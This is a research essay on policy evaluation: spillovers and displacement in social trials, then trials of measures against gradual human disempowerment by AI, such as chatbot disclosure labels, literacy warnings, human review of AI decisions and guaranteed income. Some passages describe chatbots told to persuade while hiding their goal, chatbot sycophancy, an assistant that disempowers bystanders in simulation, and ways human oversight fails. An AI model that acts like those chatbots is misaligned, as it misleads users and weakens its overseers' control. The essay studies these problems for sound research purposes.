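A trial that follows only a program's applicants won't measure harm to anyone else, even if the evaluators foresaw it. Evaluators ordinarily assume that admitting one person to a program doesn't change the outcome for another, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption. This is usually safe for one-to-one therapy but doubtful when people compete for jobs, homes or college places. In those cases the program may harm the control group, and evaluators who compare the two groups will count that harm as a benefit of the program.

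Suppose 200 people in a town apply for job training and a lottery admits 100 of them. Without the program, 40 people in each group of 100 would find work. With it, 50 of the trainees find work, but 8 of the 10 extra jobs would otherwise have gone to someone else, so the town gains only 2 jobs. The trial would show a gain of 10 jobs if the 8 people who missed out were all outside the trial, and 18 if they were all in the control group.

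| Who loses the 8 jobs | Trainees in work | Controls in work | Gain the trial reports | True net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People outside the trial | 50 | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| Half controls, half people outside | 50 | 36 | 14 | 2 |
| Controls | 50 | 32 | 18 | 2 |

A larger trial wouldn't correct this error, because its source is the comparison between groups, not chance. A program can leave both groups worse off and still look like a success. Suppose 40 people in each group would have found work without the program, but with it 38 trainees and 30 controls did. The trial would show a gain of 8 jobs when the program had caused a loss of 12.

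### Job placement in France

To measure displacement, researchers need some places without the program. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in France that included such places. The government paid private agencies to help graduates under 30 who had been unemployed or underemployed for at least six months. The agencies earned up to €2,100 per person, most of it only if the graduate found a lasting job and kept it.

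The researchers sorted 235 local labor markets into groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to offer the program to nobody and the others to offer it to 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the eligible job seekers. They then picked the individuals by a second lottery. This let them compare graduates who were not picked in areas with the program to graduates in areas without it.

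After eight months, graduates who had been unemployed at the start and received an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those in the same areas who received no offer. An ordinary trial would have measured only this difference. But the graduates without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than similar graduates in areas where no offers were made. Compared with graduates in those areas, those who received an offer were only about 0.4 points more likely to have a stable job, a difference that was not statistically significant.

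Fewer than half of those offered help took it up, so the effects on actual participants were larger. Crépon and colleagues estimate that for every 1,000 participants:

- a comparison within the same areas would credit the program with 57 stable jobs;
- a comparison with the untouched areas reduces this to 36;
- about 48 of the 2,300 eligible graduates who didn't take part lost out on a job.

That is a net loss of 12 jobs, although the margin of error easily includes zero. The estimate leaves out any losses among older or less educated job seekers, whom the researchers couldn't follow. The participants' advantage had disappeared by 12 months, so the program mostly helped some people find work a little sooner while others waited longer.

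Whether counseling harms other job seekers depends on how employers respond. Let θ be the number of vacancies for each unit of search effort, and f(θ) the rate at which a job seeker without counseling finds work. Counseling raises a participant's rate to e × f(θ), where e is greater than 1. It also adds to the total search effort, so unless firms open enough new vacancies, θ falls and everyone who wasn't counseled finds work more slowly. Nobody loses if firms expand easily, but if the number of jobs is fixed, participants' gains come entirely at other people's expense. The model predicts more displacement in a slump, when a shortage of jobs limits hiring more than how well people search.

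The data fit that prediction fairly well. In depressed areas during the 2008–09 recession, displacement reduced the chance of a stable job by 7.7 points, and there was no significant displacement elsewhere. But across the whole sample, the 2.1-point loss was significant only at the 10% level, and it was concentrated among men, which the researchers hadn't expected and couldn't explain. They also found no clear sign that displacement grew with the share of graduates offered help, though it should have. However, eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so offering help to 75% of them instead of 25% raised the share of all young job seekers offered help by less than 10 points. Even with 235 labor markets, the experiment had too little statistical power to settle the question.

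### Ban the box

Some policies have no nonparticipants to compare with. In the United States, many job application forms include a box that people with a criminal record must tick. "Ban the box" laws remove it and make employers wait until later in the hiring process to ask. Supporters hoped this would get more people with records into work and reduce racial gaps in employment. The effects depend on what employers do when they can't see who has a record, and they may try to guess which applicants have one.

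For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect. They varied the applicant's race and criminal record at random. Before the change, employers that asked about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without one. Among these employers, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants, and the gap grew to 43% after the employers removed the question. Agan and Starr think employers overestimated how many Black applicants had felony convictions and relied on that estimate when they could no longer ask.

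The exaggeration matters because it reduces callbacks for Black applicants as a group. Suppose an employer calls back 100 of every 1,000 applicants without a record and 61 of every 1,000 with one, and 30% of young Black applicants have a record. The employer then calls back about 88 of every 1,000 young Black applicants. If the box is removed and the employer correctly guesses 30%, the total stays at about 88, but some callbacks shift from applicants without records to those with them. If the employer believes the figure is 60%, the total falls to about 77, though applicants with records still do better than the 61 per 1,000 they had before.

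Studies that use fictitious applicants can measure callbacks but not employment. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, used the government's monthly Current Population Survey to compare employment before and after places adopted the laws between 2004 and 2014. They found that employment fell by 3.4 percentage points among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. Employment rose in some other groups, including older Black men without degrees, so the laws seem to have moved jobs between groups without reducing the total. As in France, the losses were larger when unemployment was high, perhaps because employers with plenty of applicants can turn whole groups away and still fill their jobs.

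If that is right, the laws backfired on their aim of narrowing racial gaps. That wouldn't show that they also backfired on their main aim, because the survey doesn't identify people with criminal records.

Later work suggests that the employment result depends on which survey is used. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser (2025) corrected errors in the list of laws. The result from the Current Population Survey barely changed, but the much larger American Community Survey showed no detectable effect. Chance would not easily explain the difference between the two estimates, and Burton and Wasser found no evidence that differences in the surveys' samples or weights were responsible.

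*Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) extended the period to 2019. It found that employment among young Black men without degrees fell by three to four points under the laws up to 2014 and rose by about two points afterwards, with no statistically significant effect overall. A tighter labor market after 2014 could explain the change, but Kaestner and Wang suspect that the early result was a fluke. It came mainly from laws that covered only state government jobs. Those laws appeared to cut the group's employment by about 10 points, although only about 2% of the group held such jobs. The apparent harm was also close to zero in places with many state employees, where it should have been greatest if the laws were the cause.

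The study also tested whether the laws appeared to affect disability, which they shouldn't. Ten of the 45 estimates were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. The estimates aren't independent, but the excess is still a reason to distrust significant results from similar comparisons, including those that found harm.

Kaestner and Wang also review three studies that could identify people with criminal records. In one, these people's employment fell by two to three percentage points after a Massachusetts law, though their prospects may already have been diverging from other people's. A Seattle law had no detectable effect. Across the country, the laws made young adults with convictions about four percentage points more likely to hold a public sector job. Weak enforcement may explain some of the findings of no effect. In 2016, a fifth of businesses in the Minneapolis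 area still asked the banned question about criminal records.

The field experiment is good evidence that employers responded in a way that hurt Black applicants without records, but the evidence that this reduced Black men's employment is much weaker. Zatz objects in *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences Part I* that even if the research is correct, critics of the laws blame the wrong party and ignore cumulative effects. Who is to blame doesn't change the net impact, since a government has to choose a policy for the employers it has. Cumulative effects could change it, for instance if employers who hired more people with records became less wary of them, but showing this would take years of data.

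### When the neighbors gain

Spillovers can also help people, in which case a trial of individuals understates a program's benefit. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), Egger, Haushofer and colleagues studied one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. They randomized which of 653 villages received money and varied the share of villages that received it from one wider area to another. The payments came to more than 15% of the local economy's annual output.

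About a year and a half later, recipients were consuming roughly 12% more than they would have without the payments, and households that had received nothing were consuming roughly 13% more. Recipients spent much of the money locally, which raised their neighbors' earnings. Prices rose by only about 0.1% on average, and each dollar given increased local economic activity by an estimated $2.50. If researchers had compared recipients with their neighbors, as an ordinary trial might, they could have concluded that $1,000 had almost no effect on consumption.

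A multiplier this large probably depended on the setting. The money came from donors abroad rather than local taxes, and local businesses seem to have had spare capacity. In a town where shops and workers were already fully occupied, the same payments might mostly have raised prices, which would have hurt the neighbors.

### Does crime move around the corner?

Hot spots policing could raise or lower crime on nearby streets. Extra patrols on one street may send burglars to the next one, or may make them wary of the whole neighborhood. If nearby streets serve as the control group, crime that moves to them will make the patrols look more effective than they are, so evaluators usually measure crime separately in a zone around each hot spot.

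*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests, of which 62 reported a noteworthy reduction in crime. Where researchers also measured crime nearby, it was more likely to have fallen than risen. However, a single study can easily miss displacement, the movement of crime to other places. If patrols prevent 15 of the 100 crimes at a hot spot, and all 15 move to surrounding streets that normally have 600, crime there rises by only 2.5%, which is less than the roughly 4% by which the count would vary by chance. Combining many studies makes such a small rise easier to detect, but measuring crime on adjacent streets can't show whether offenders went across town.

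*Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports less encouraging results from the largest experiment. The researchers worked with the city of Bogotá, which randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled patrols, better municipal services such as street lighting, both, or neither. Crime fell modestly on the treated streets, but some of it, especially property crime, seemed to move nearby. The researchers could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2–3%. They also found suggestive evidence that murders and rapes fell by about 5% across the city, perhaps because people who commit violence in anger don't look for another street. Patrols may therefore prevent impulsive crimes but displace planned ones, a difference that a single average for all crime would not show.

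### Policies that reach millions

National policies can have effects that no local experiment would produce, and researchers have measured many of these effects by comparing people just inside and just outside a policy's reach, or before and after the policy changed. *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies* (Hendren and Sprung-Keyser, 2020) compares 133 American policy changes from the past half century by dividing what each policy was worth to its recipients by its net cost to the government. If a program costs $1,000 per person, is worth $1,200 to the recipient and later brings back $400 in taxes, the ratio is 1,200/600, or 2.

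Spending on the health and education of poor children had the highest ratios, averaging more than 5. Many of these policies paid for themselves, because the children earned more as adults, paid more tax and needed less support. Most policies for adults had ratios between about 0.5 and 2. At a ratio of 0.5, recipients gain 50 cents for every dollar that taxpayers lose, which may be a poor use of money. But a policy that backfired would usually have a negative ratio, so the typical policy for adults helped its recipients at a cost to taxpayers.

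This is a better record than Rossi's iron law would suggest and adds to the large-scale successes Rossi himself listed. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser could include only policies whose effects someone had already estimated, so their sample isn't random. Cash, tax credits and health insurance are also valuable to recipients almost by definition, whereas a delinquency program is valuable only if it changes behavior. Most of the underlying studies compare people a policy reached with people it didn't, so they can miss displacement, as a trial can.

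### Trial results and Forrester's caution

Forrester was concerned with how a whole city or country responds to a policy over decades. A typical trial gives a program to a few hundred people in a city that otherwise stays the same, and measures the results a year or two later. In such a trial, the French program would have looked like a success and the Kenyan payments might have appeared to have no effect, and both conclusions would have been wrong. The share of trials that find harm, whether 3% or 20%, therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often policies backfire once the whole city or country has responded.

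Null findings are somewhat more informative, because a program that doesn't change its own participants usually gives the rest of society little to respond to. The many null results therefore support Forrester's prediction that most policies achieve little, but not his explanation that feedback cancels their effects. For example, Houston police telephoned crime victims who mainly wanted their property back, and feedback isn't needed to explain why the calls had no effect.

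The French experiment comes closer to what he described, because the labor market offset a real gain for participants. But in Kenya the local economy multiplied the gain. Feedback can either offset or multiply a program's gains, and too few studies of this kind exist to know which is more common. The policies for poor children also complicate his claim that short-run and long-run effects usually conflict. The government paid for them early and was repaid decades later, which fits his remark that good policies can look bad at first. But the children didn't have to suffer in the short run to benefit later.

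Trials provide the least evidence on Forrester's claim that people push the few sensitive points in a system the wrong way. Stevenson limits her conclusions to programs of modest scope, and argues that nobody can pilot a systemic reform before scaling it up. That is true of a new constitution or a national currency, but less true of reforms that a country can introduce city by city. The French and Kenyan studies show how to pilot such reforms.

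A direct test of his caution would randomize whole cities, count newcomers and outsiders as well as the original residents, and continue for at least a decade. If ten-year changes in employment rates across similar cities have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, detecting a one-point effect with 80% power would take about 140 cities in each group. Few countries have that many cities, and few governments would keep a policy unchanged for that long.

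Comparing states or cities that adopted a policy at different times is cheaper and can cover decades, but the results can be uncertain. In the dispute over ban-the-box laws, two government surveys of the same country gave different results for the same laws.

Another test would check Forrester's warning about intuition. Before a set of policies took effect, experienced officials and system modelers would each publish forecasts of the outcomes at two, ten and twenty years. The policies would have to come from a list drawn up in advance, such as every major housing law passed in a given year. If Forrester is right, the officials would be too hopeful about most of the policies and wrong about the direction of the effect for a few important ones, and the modelers would do better on both counts. If the modelers did no better, a government would have little reason to prefer their warnings to its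 own judgment.

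## Tests of measures meant to keep people in control of AI

Nobody can randomize whole societies to see which lose control to AI, but some proposed remedies have parts small enough to test in ordinary trials. Researchers have tested warnings about persuasive chatbots, for example, and guaranteed incomes. These trials are the closest thing to direct evidence on how often measures against gradual disempowerment would help, do nothing or backfire.

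### What people have proposed

Kulveit and colleagues sort the possible measures into four kinds:

- monitoring human influence, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares that go to labor and capital;
- limiting AI influence, for example by requiring human oversight of critical decisions or taxing the revenue that AI generates;
- strengthening human influence, for example through faster and more representative democratic processes, or AI "delegates" that argue for a person's interests;
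- aligning the whole system, which is still a research question about how the economy, culture and the state could absorb very capable AI and go on serving people.

Later authors have mostly added detail. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that forecasting methods or long-term studies might detect a slow loss of human control in armed forces. The EU's AI Act already requires human oversight, and according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the people in charge must be able to spot anomalies, stay alert to their own over-reliance and override the system. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* discusses ways for people to contest automated decisions, but argues that people who delegate too much will lose the ability to use them.

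Kulveit and colleagues warn that some of these measures could backfire. If AI takes over most paid work, a government might tax the proceeds and support everyone. Citizens would then depend on the state for income, but the state would no longer depend on their taxes, so a measure meant to make up for their lost economic influence could reduce their political influence. Limits on AI also mean giving up some of its benefits, so companies and countries have a reason to evade them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

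No published trial appears to have used disempowerment as its outcome. The closest is a computer simulation, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), in which an AI assistant helps one user while a bystander is present. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to work out the user's goal, the bystander lost power in 96% of the simulated environments, compared with 27% when it tried to maximize the user's power to affect events. Simulated agents can't show how people would respond, but a trial that followed only an assistant's users would miss harm to bystanders.

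### Labels and warnings

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether this protects people. In the last week of July, 1,500 adults in the UK chatted with gpt-5.6-terra, which argued for one of 60 policies and had been told to persuade with facts and hide its goal. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

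Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure, 13.1 points with the label and 6.3 points with the instructions. The label's null result is unusually informative because the trial was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction, a limit the researchers had set in advance. The label probably failed because it told people what they already knew. At least 98% of each group realized they had been talking to an AI, and 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

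Disclosing the instructions roughly halved the chatbot's influence. It also made people rate the campaign's methods as less acceptable and support stronger penalties for it. But a dishonest campaign would have an incentive to publish false instructions, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

A general warning may work without the campaign's cooperation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, which had been instructed to change their minds. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that people can prompt language models to persuade and that the models may emphasize one side of an issue. Across two experiments, the warnings reduced persuasion by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). Also telling participants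 which side the chatbot would argue made no detectable difference.

That 48% is an average of percentages. On a 100-point scale, the warnings reduced the shift in attitudes by an average of 2.1 points, and the average shift without them was 8.4 points. These two averages weight the experiments differently, so dividing 2.1 by 8.4 doesn't give the true percentage reduction, but "half" may overstate it.

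Participants' trust in AI hardly changed, which suggests that the warning didn't just make them suspicious of everything. But neither study tested whether people could recognize a good argument. A warning that led people to ignore a chatbot's accurate argument would count as a success in these trials, even though it wouldn't have protected them from anything.

#### Labels that mislead

Labels can also change how people judge unlabeled content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarizes older research on the "implied truth effect", in which putting warnings on only some disputed items makes people find the others more credible, even after researchers explain how the labeling works.

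Warning labels on false posts can help or harm, depending on how many of the posts they reach. Suppose people believe 30% of false posts, and a label lowers this to 20% for posts that carry it but raises it to 40% for those that don't. If moderators label 60 of every 100 false posts, people will believe 28% of them overall, a small benefit. If they label only 40, people will believe 32%, and the policy backfires. Newer work on labels for AI content is less worrying. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that the labels made content seem less accurate but had "limited broader effects".

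*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 preregistered experiments, with more than 3,000 participants, in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. It also describes one in which people rated identical paintings lower when they were labeled as made by AI. The lost trust is a side effect if a label is meant to tell people where something came from, but a label meant to help them judge quality backfires whenever it puts them off accurate or good work. Lower trust and ratings also give people who use AI a reason not to disclose it.

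### Does human review catch errors?

The most popular way to limit AI's influence is to require a person to approve its decisions. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do the checking these rules require, and that the rules make flawed systems look acceptable. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes another older experiment, in which a computer-generated score did not make people's decisions more accurate and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them.

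*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from the summer of 2025, found a smaller but still serious problem with a real chatbot. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three patients. After adjustment, these doctors scored 14 points lower out of 100 than the other half. If both groups did equally well on the three patients whose advice had no added errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors consulted the chatbot, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

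All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, so the trial shows that trained reviewers can miss a lot. It doesn't show that the training failed, because it had no untrained doctors for comparison.

The advice was bad for half of the patients in that trial, far more than a hospital would tolerate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial with a more accurate system, PulmoFoundation. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Pathologists harmfully adopted its error in 12 of those, which is 10% of the errors and 0.2% of all readings. They didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they may have made their own mistakes in some of those readings.

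#### What reviewers add

These trials compare good advice with bad advice, or people who have an AI with people who don't. To find out whether human review is worth requiring, researchers also need to compare AI with human review to AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2026 trial that allows this comparison. Doctors who worked with an AI made better diagnoses than doctors who used conventional resources, but they did not clearly do better than the AI alone. If that result is typical, human review adds little accuracy. It could still preserve human influence if reviewers have the authority to refuse for reasons other than accuracy and sometimes do so.

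Some studies of oversight don't fully test whether reviewers make the right decisions. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) tested which of an AI's outputs would reach a reviewer in a public service, but observed no reviewers' decisions. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) had three experts assess 280 runs of AI-assisted social science and concluded that human oversight makes it reliable. In the version with the most oversight, the paper counted a run as a success if the lead researcher found a flaw and refused to approve the result. Stopping bad research is useful, but by this standard a reviewer who found fault with every result and rejected it would succeed every time. A fair test would also count the sound results that reviewers rejected.

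*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that reviewing general-purpose AI is incoherent, because agencies adopt it to save time on analysis and a proper review would use up the time saved. This is a strong objection when the reviewer has to redo the analysis, but some work is much quicker to check than to do. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt cases met the legal requirements for a ruling against someone who hadn't responded. With an AI tool that cited the relevant documents, they were about 5 points more accurate and took over 25% less time. The study only compared people using the tool with people working without it, so it doesn't show how well users caught the tool's mistakes.

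### Helping people notice errors

The best result for doctors comes from a June 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. It gave 72 doctors with AI training access to ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six fictional patients, again with serious errors in the advice on three. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, yellow or green rating of its advice on each patient. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

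The colored ratings came from three other language models, so the doctors depended less on one AI partly because they could rely on several. Using several models may be a sensible way to reduce mistakes in a hospital, but it is a poor way to preserve human influence, and it would fail if all the models made the same error.

Explanations have a worse record. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. In five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while links to sources helped people tell them apart. Explanations that make people accept more wrong answers backfire in the strict sense, because they were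 meant to help people judge the answers.

Forced reflection makes people think before they can accept an AI's answer, for instance by requiring them to commit to their own answer before they see it. According to *AI Watchdog*, it reduces over-reliance more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. Nobody appears to have tested whether it protects people from manipulation in a longer conversation, which is where a persuasive chatbot would influence them.

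#### Teaching people about AI

Lessons about AI have had mixed results. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, May 2026) reported an experiment on chatbots' tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Sixty people ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and then revised them. Everyone watched a video that introduced the problem. About half then learned specific ways to counter it, such as leaving their own assumptions out of a prompt, while the rest learned general tips for writing prompts.

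The specific training did not improve people's final rankings. GPT-4o became less likely to repeat a wrong item in the position where the user had put it. But it had matched the trained group's wrong placements more closely to begin with, so some of the drop may be a return to normal.

The clearest case of a lesson doing harm is a small Estonian trial from October 2024. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 high school students eight math puzzles with answers from ChatGPT-4o, half of which were wrong. Some students had first read a short text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it.

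| | Read the full text | Read only an introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 49% | 56% |
| Correct answers rejected | 37% | 19% |
| Right choice about whether to use the answer | 57% | 62.5% |

The difference in wrong answers accepted was not significant, with a 95% interval from about 27 points lower to 13 points higher, so the text might have greatly reduced over-reliance or made it worse. The increase in correct answers rejected was significant. By the definitions used here, this counts as a null effect on the main target and harm to a second outcome. The method was also flawed, because the researchers dropped five students who had read the full text in under 30 seconds, which removed careless readers from only one group.

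General distrust of AI also does more harm as AI improves. If the students had used a model that was wrong only 5% of the time, and had accepted correct and incorrect answers at the same rates as before, those who read the full text would have chosen correctly 63% of the time, compared with 79% for the others.

People may also need practice without AI. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants recognized misinformation much better with an AI's help, but their accuracy without it declined over four weeks. The researchers think short-term dependence or fatigue could explain part of the drop. If dependence is the cause, using AI to recognize misinformation could leave people less able to recognize it on their own.

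### Guaranteed income and public participation

If AI reduces the demand for human labor, a guaranteed income could keep people from losing all their economic power. OpenResearch, a nonprofit backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, ran an American trial that gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others $50 a month.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) found that the larger payments reduced labor market participation by 4.1 percentage points. Recipients' income from other sources fell by about $1,800 a year, or roughly 16 cents for every extra dollar they received. The 19th (2024) reported that they worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and that much of the decline was among people under 30, who were more likely to be looking for education or training. The *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study*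 (City of Alameda, 2026) found that recipients in a California program worked about as many hours as the control group, but fewer had full-time jobs and more worked part time.

These reductions in work would count as a backfire if the payments were meant to increase employment. If the payments are meant to protect people who lose jobs to AI, the reductions are a side effect, and some recipients may have welcomed the extra time. According to The Hill, recipients' physical health was largely unchanged, and their stress returned after the first year.

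The political results bear most directly on disempowerment. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that an extra $1,000 a month led to no significant change in voting, party loyalty, opinions on policy, trust in institutions or support for democracy.

One exception, relevant to Kulveit and colleagues' worry about dependence on the state, is that recipients came to view their state's governor more favorably, although the money came from nonprofits. OpenResearch suggests that people in a better mood felt better about whoever was in office. A government that paid the money itself might gain more goodwill, which could make voters less willing to challenge it. The trial can't test this, because the participants didn't owe their income to the state and lived in an economy that still needed workers.

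Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public discuss a policy and make recommendations, are a more direct way to strengthen public influence. A trial could easily measure whether the members became better informed. It would be harder to find out whether a government would follow their advice once it no longer needed citizens' labor or taxes. Researchers could partly test this by randomly choosing which city councils hold an assembly and comparing the councils' decisions over several years. However, Kulveit and colleagues doubt that giving citizens more direct control would help if AI were also shaping the culture in which they form their opinions.

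### A small tally

The table lists the main results of the randomized trials above that tested a protective measure and reported its effect clearly enough to classify.

| Measure | Trial | AI model and date | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about AI persuasion | Orchinik and Rand | GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.5, September 2026 | Change in attitudes | Benefit |
| "AI-generated" label | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | gpt-5.6-terra, July 2026 | Change in attitudes | Null |
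| Label plus the chatbot's instructions | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | gpt-5.6-terra, July 2026 | Change in attitudes | Benefit |
| Accuracy ratings for doctors | *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* | ChatGPT-5.1, June 2026 | Diagnostic score | Benefit |
| Training against sycophancy | Koyuturk and colleagues | GPT-4o, May 2026 | Final rankings | Null |
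| Text about ChatGPT | Puppart and Aru | ChatGPT-4o, October 2024 | Wrong answers accepted | Null, with harm to a second outcome |
| Guaranteed income | OpenResearch | None | Political views and activity | Null |

Of the seven results, three were benefits, four were null, and none showed backfire on the main outcome. Seven results are too few to show that backfire is rare. If one in three such measures backfired, and trials always detected it, seven independent tests would still find no backfire about 6% of the time. Three of the results also came from trials with 36 to 72 participants, which could easily have missed a harmful effect.

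The totals depend heavily on which studies count as tests of these measures. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that lessons improved how students managed their use of a language model, and *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that writers relied less on an AI that researchers described as having values. With both included, five of nine results would be benefits. Anyone who thinks AI disclosure should preserve trust in honest work could instead add the 13 disclosure experiments to the original seven, and 13 of the 20 results would then be backfires.

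Most of these trials also measured people's responses within a single session, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that people may stop paying attention to a disclosure once they have seen it many times. The table includes no test of monitoring, taxes on AI or citizens' assemblies. The trials it does include changed only the measure, so they could not have detected how organizations might adapt to it. For example, campaigns might respond to a compulsory warning by building more persuasive chatbots, and an agency that had to employ human reviewers might hand more decisions to AI because someone would be signing them off.

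## When the risk of backfire justifies waiting

The trials of protective measures included no tax on AI revenue and no national system for tracking human influence. Governments may have to decide on such measures before anyone knows whether they backfire. Forrester's caution could lead a government to do any of three things:

- presume against a measure until its supporters show that it is safe;
- pilot it on a small scale and wait for the results;
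- adopt it now, watch for harm and keep it easy to reverse.

### What each kind of caution requires

A presumption against acting makes sense only if a measure's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit, so justifying one requires evidence about the size and frequency of both. The criminologist John MacDonald defends a strict version in Vital City's *The Precautionary Principle*. He argues that if a policy could do harm and nobody is nearly certain that it is safe, "the burden of proof about absence of harm" falls on whoever proposes it. Few policies could meet this standard. Even the hypothetical drug treatment trial with 10,000 people in each group couldn't rule out a one-point rise in drug use.

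It is also unclear who bears the burden with AI. A company that replaces its staff with AI is proposing an action too, and that change isn't nearly certain to be harmless. If the principle applies to companies as well as regulators, it doesn't favor leaving things as they are.

Piloting a program first requires evidence that the small version will behave like the full one, that any harm will appear before the pilot ends, and that the delay will do little damage. A pilot of the French job placement program that followed only individuals would have met the last two conditions but not the first.

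Adopting a program and watching for harm works only if the harm shows up early in something that someone measures. Self-reported smoking rose within 12 weeks in the Adolescent Transitions Program, but nobody found significant harm from the Cambridge-Somerville program until decades after it ended. Officials must also be willing to stop the program, and those in California were not when a trial of their prison visits produced bad results. *SUPPORT Tools for evidence-informed health Policymaking (STP) 17* suggests that policymakers admit at the start that the evidence is incomplete, which lowers the political risk and lets them plan ways to change course. Vital City's *Confronting Radical Uncertainty* argues that evaluators should concentrate more on feedback and improvement because social change is hard to predict.

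### Testing programs as doctors test medicines

Joan McCord spent much of her career trying to persuade evaluators to look for harm. In *Cures That Harm* (2003), she described five types of crime prevention program that seemed promising in theory and in practice but did harm. Unless researchers test social programs for safety as well as efficacy, she wrote, choosing among them "will remain a dangerous guess". *First Do No Harm* (2010), a blog post about her article, compares such safety testing with what people expect of drug companies, which must study side effects before a medicine is widely used.

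McCord wanted every evaluation to have a control group, because participants often praise programs that harm them. She also wanted evaluators to measure many outcomes, since a program might reduce crime while increasing alcohol abuse or mental illness. She thought editors helped keep findings of harm hidden because they saw nothing constructive in them. Evaluators may also have to look for harm to people other than the participants. *First Do No Harm* describes a program in which volunteers visited prisoners to make their thinking less antisocial. The program worked, but the volunteers' thinking became more antisocial.

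Drug developers usually test a medicine on a few dozen people, then run larger trials, and keep collecting reports of side effects after it goes on sale. Social programs don't have to go through a process like this. *Europe Needs a Central, Transparent, and Evidence-Based Approval Process* points out that anyone in Europe can introduce a program to prevent drug use or other risky behavior without getting approval first, and calls for a central body to approve such programs.

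The comparison with medicine has limits. Most pills affect a patient in much the same way whether a thousand or a million other people take them. But a job program may take jobs from people outside it as it grows, and a rule for AI companies gives them a reason to redesign their products around it. Safety tests on a few hundred people would miss both effects.

People can also die when testing delays something useful. Chalmers (2003), in *Trying to Do More Good than Harm in Policy and Practice*, gives one example of harm from acting without evidence and one of harm from delay. As a young doctor in the 1960s, he passed on Benjamin Spock's advice that babies should sleep on their stomachs, which sounded sensible because a baby on its back might choke on vomit. The advice led to thousands of deaths, perhaps tens of thousands. His example of delay is a short, cheap course of steroids for women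 about to give birth prematurely. The first trial appeared in 1972, but nobody published a systematic review of the trials until 1989, so most obstetricians didn't realize how well the treatment worked. Chalmers thinks tens of thousands of premature babies probably suffered and died unnecessarily. Because the trials had already been done, this example is a better argument for faster reviews than for acting without evidence.

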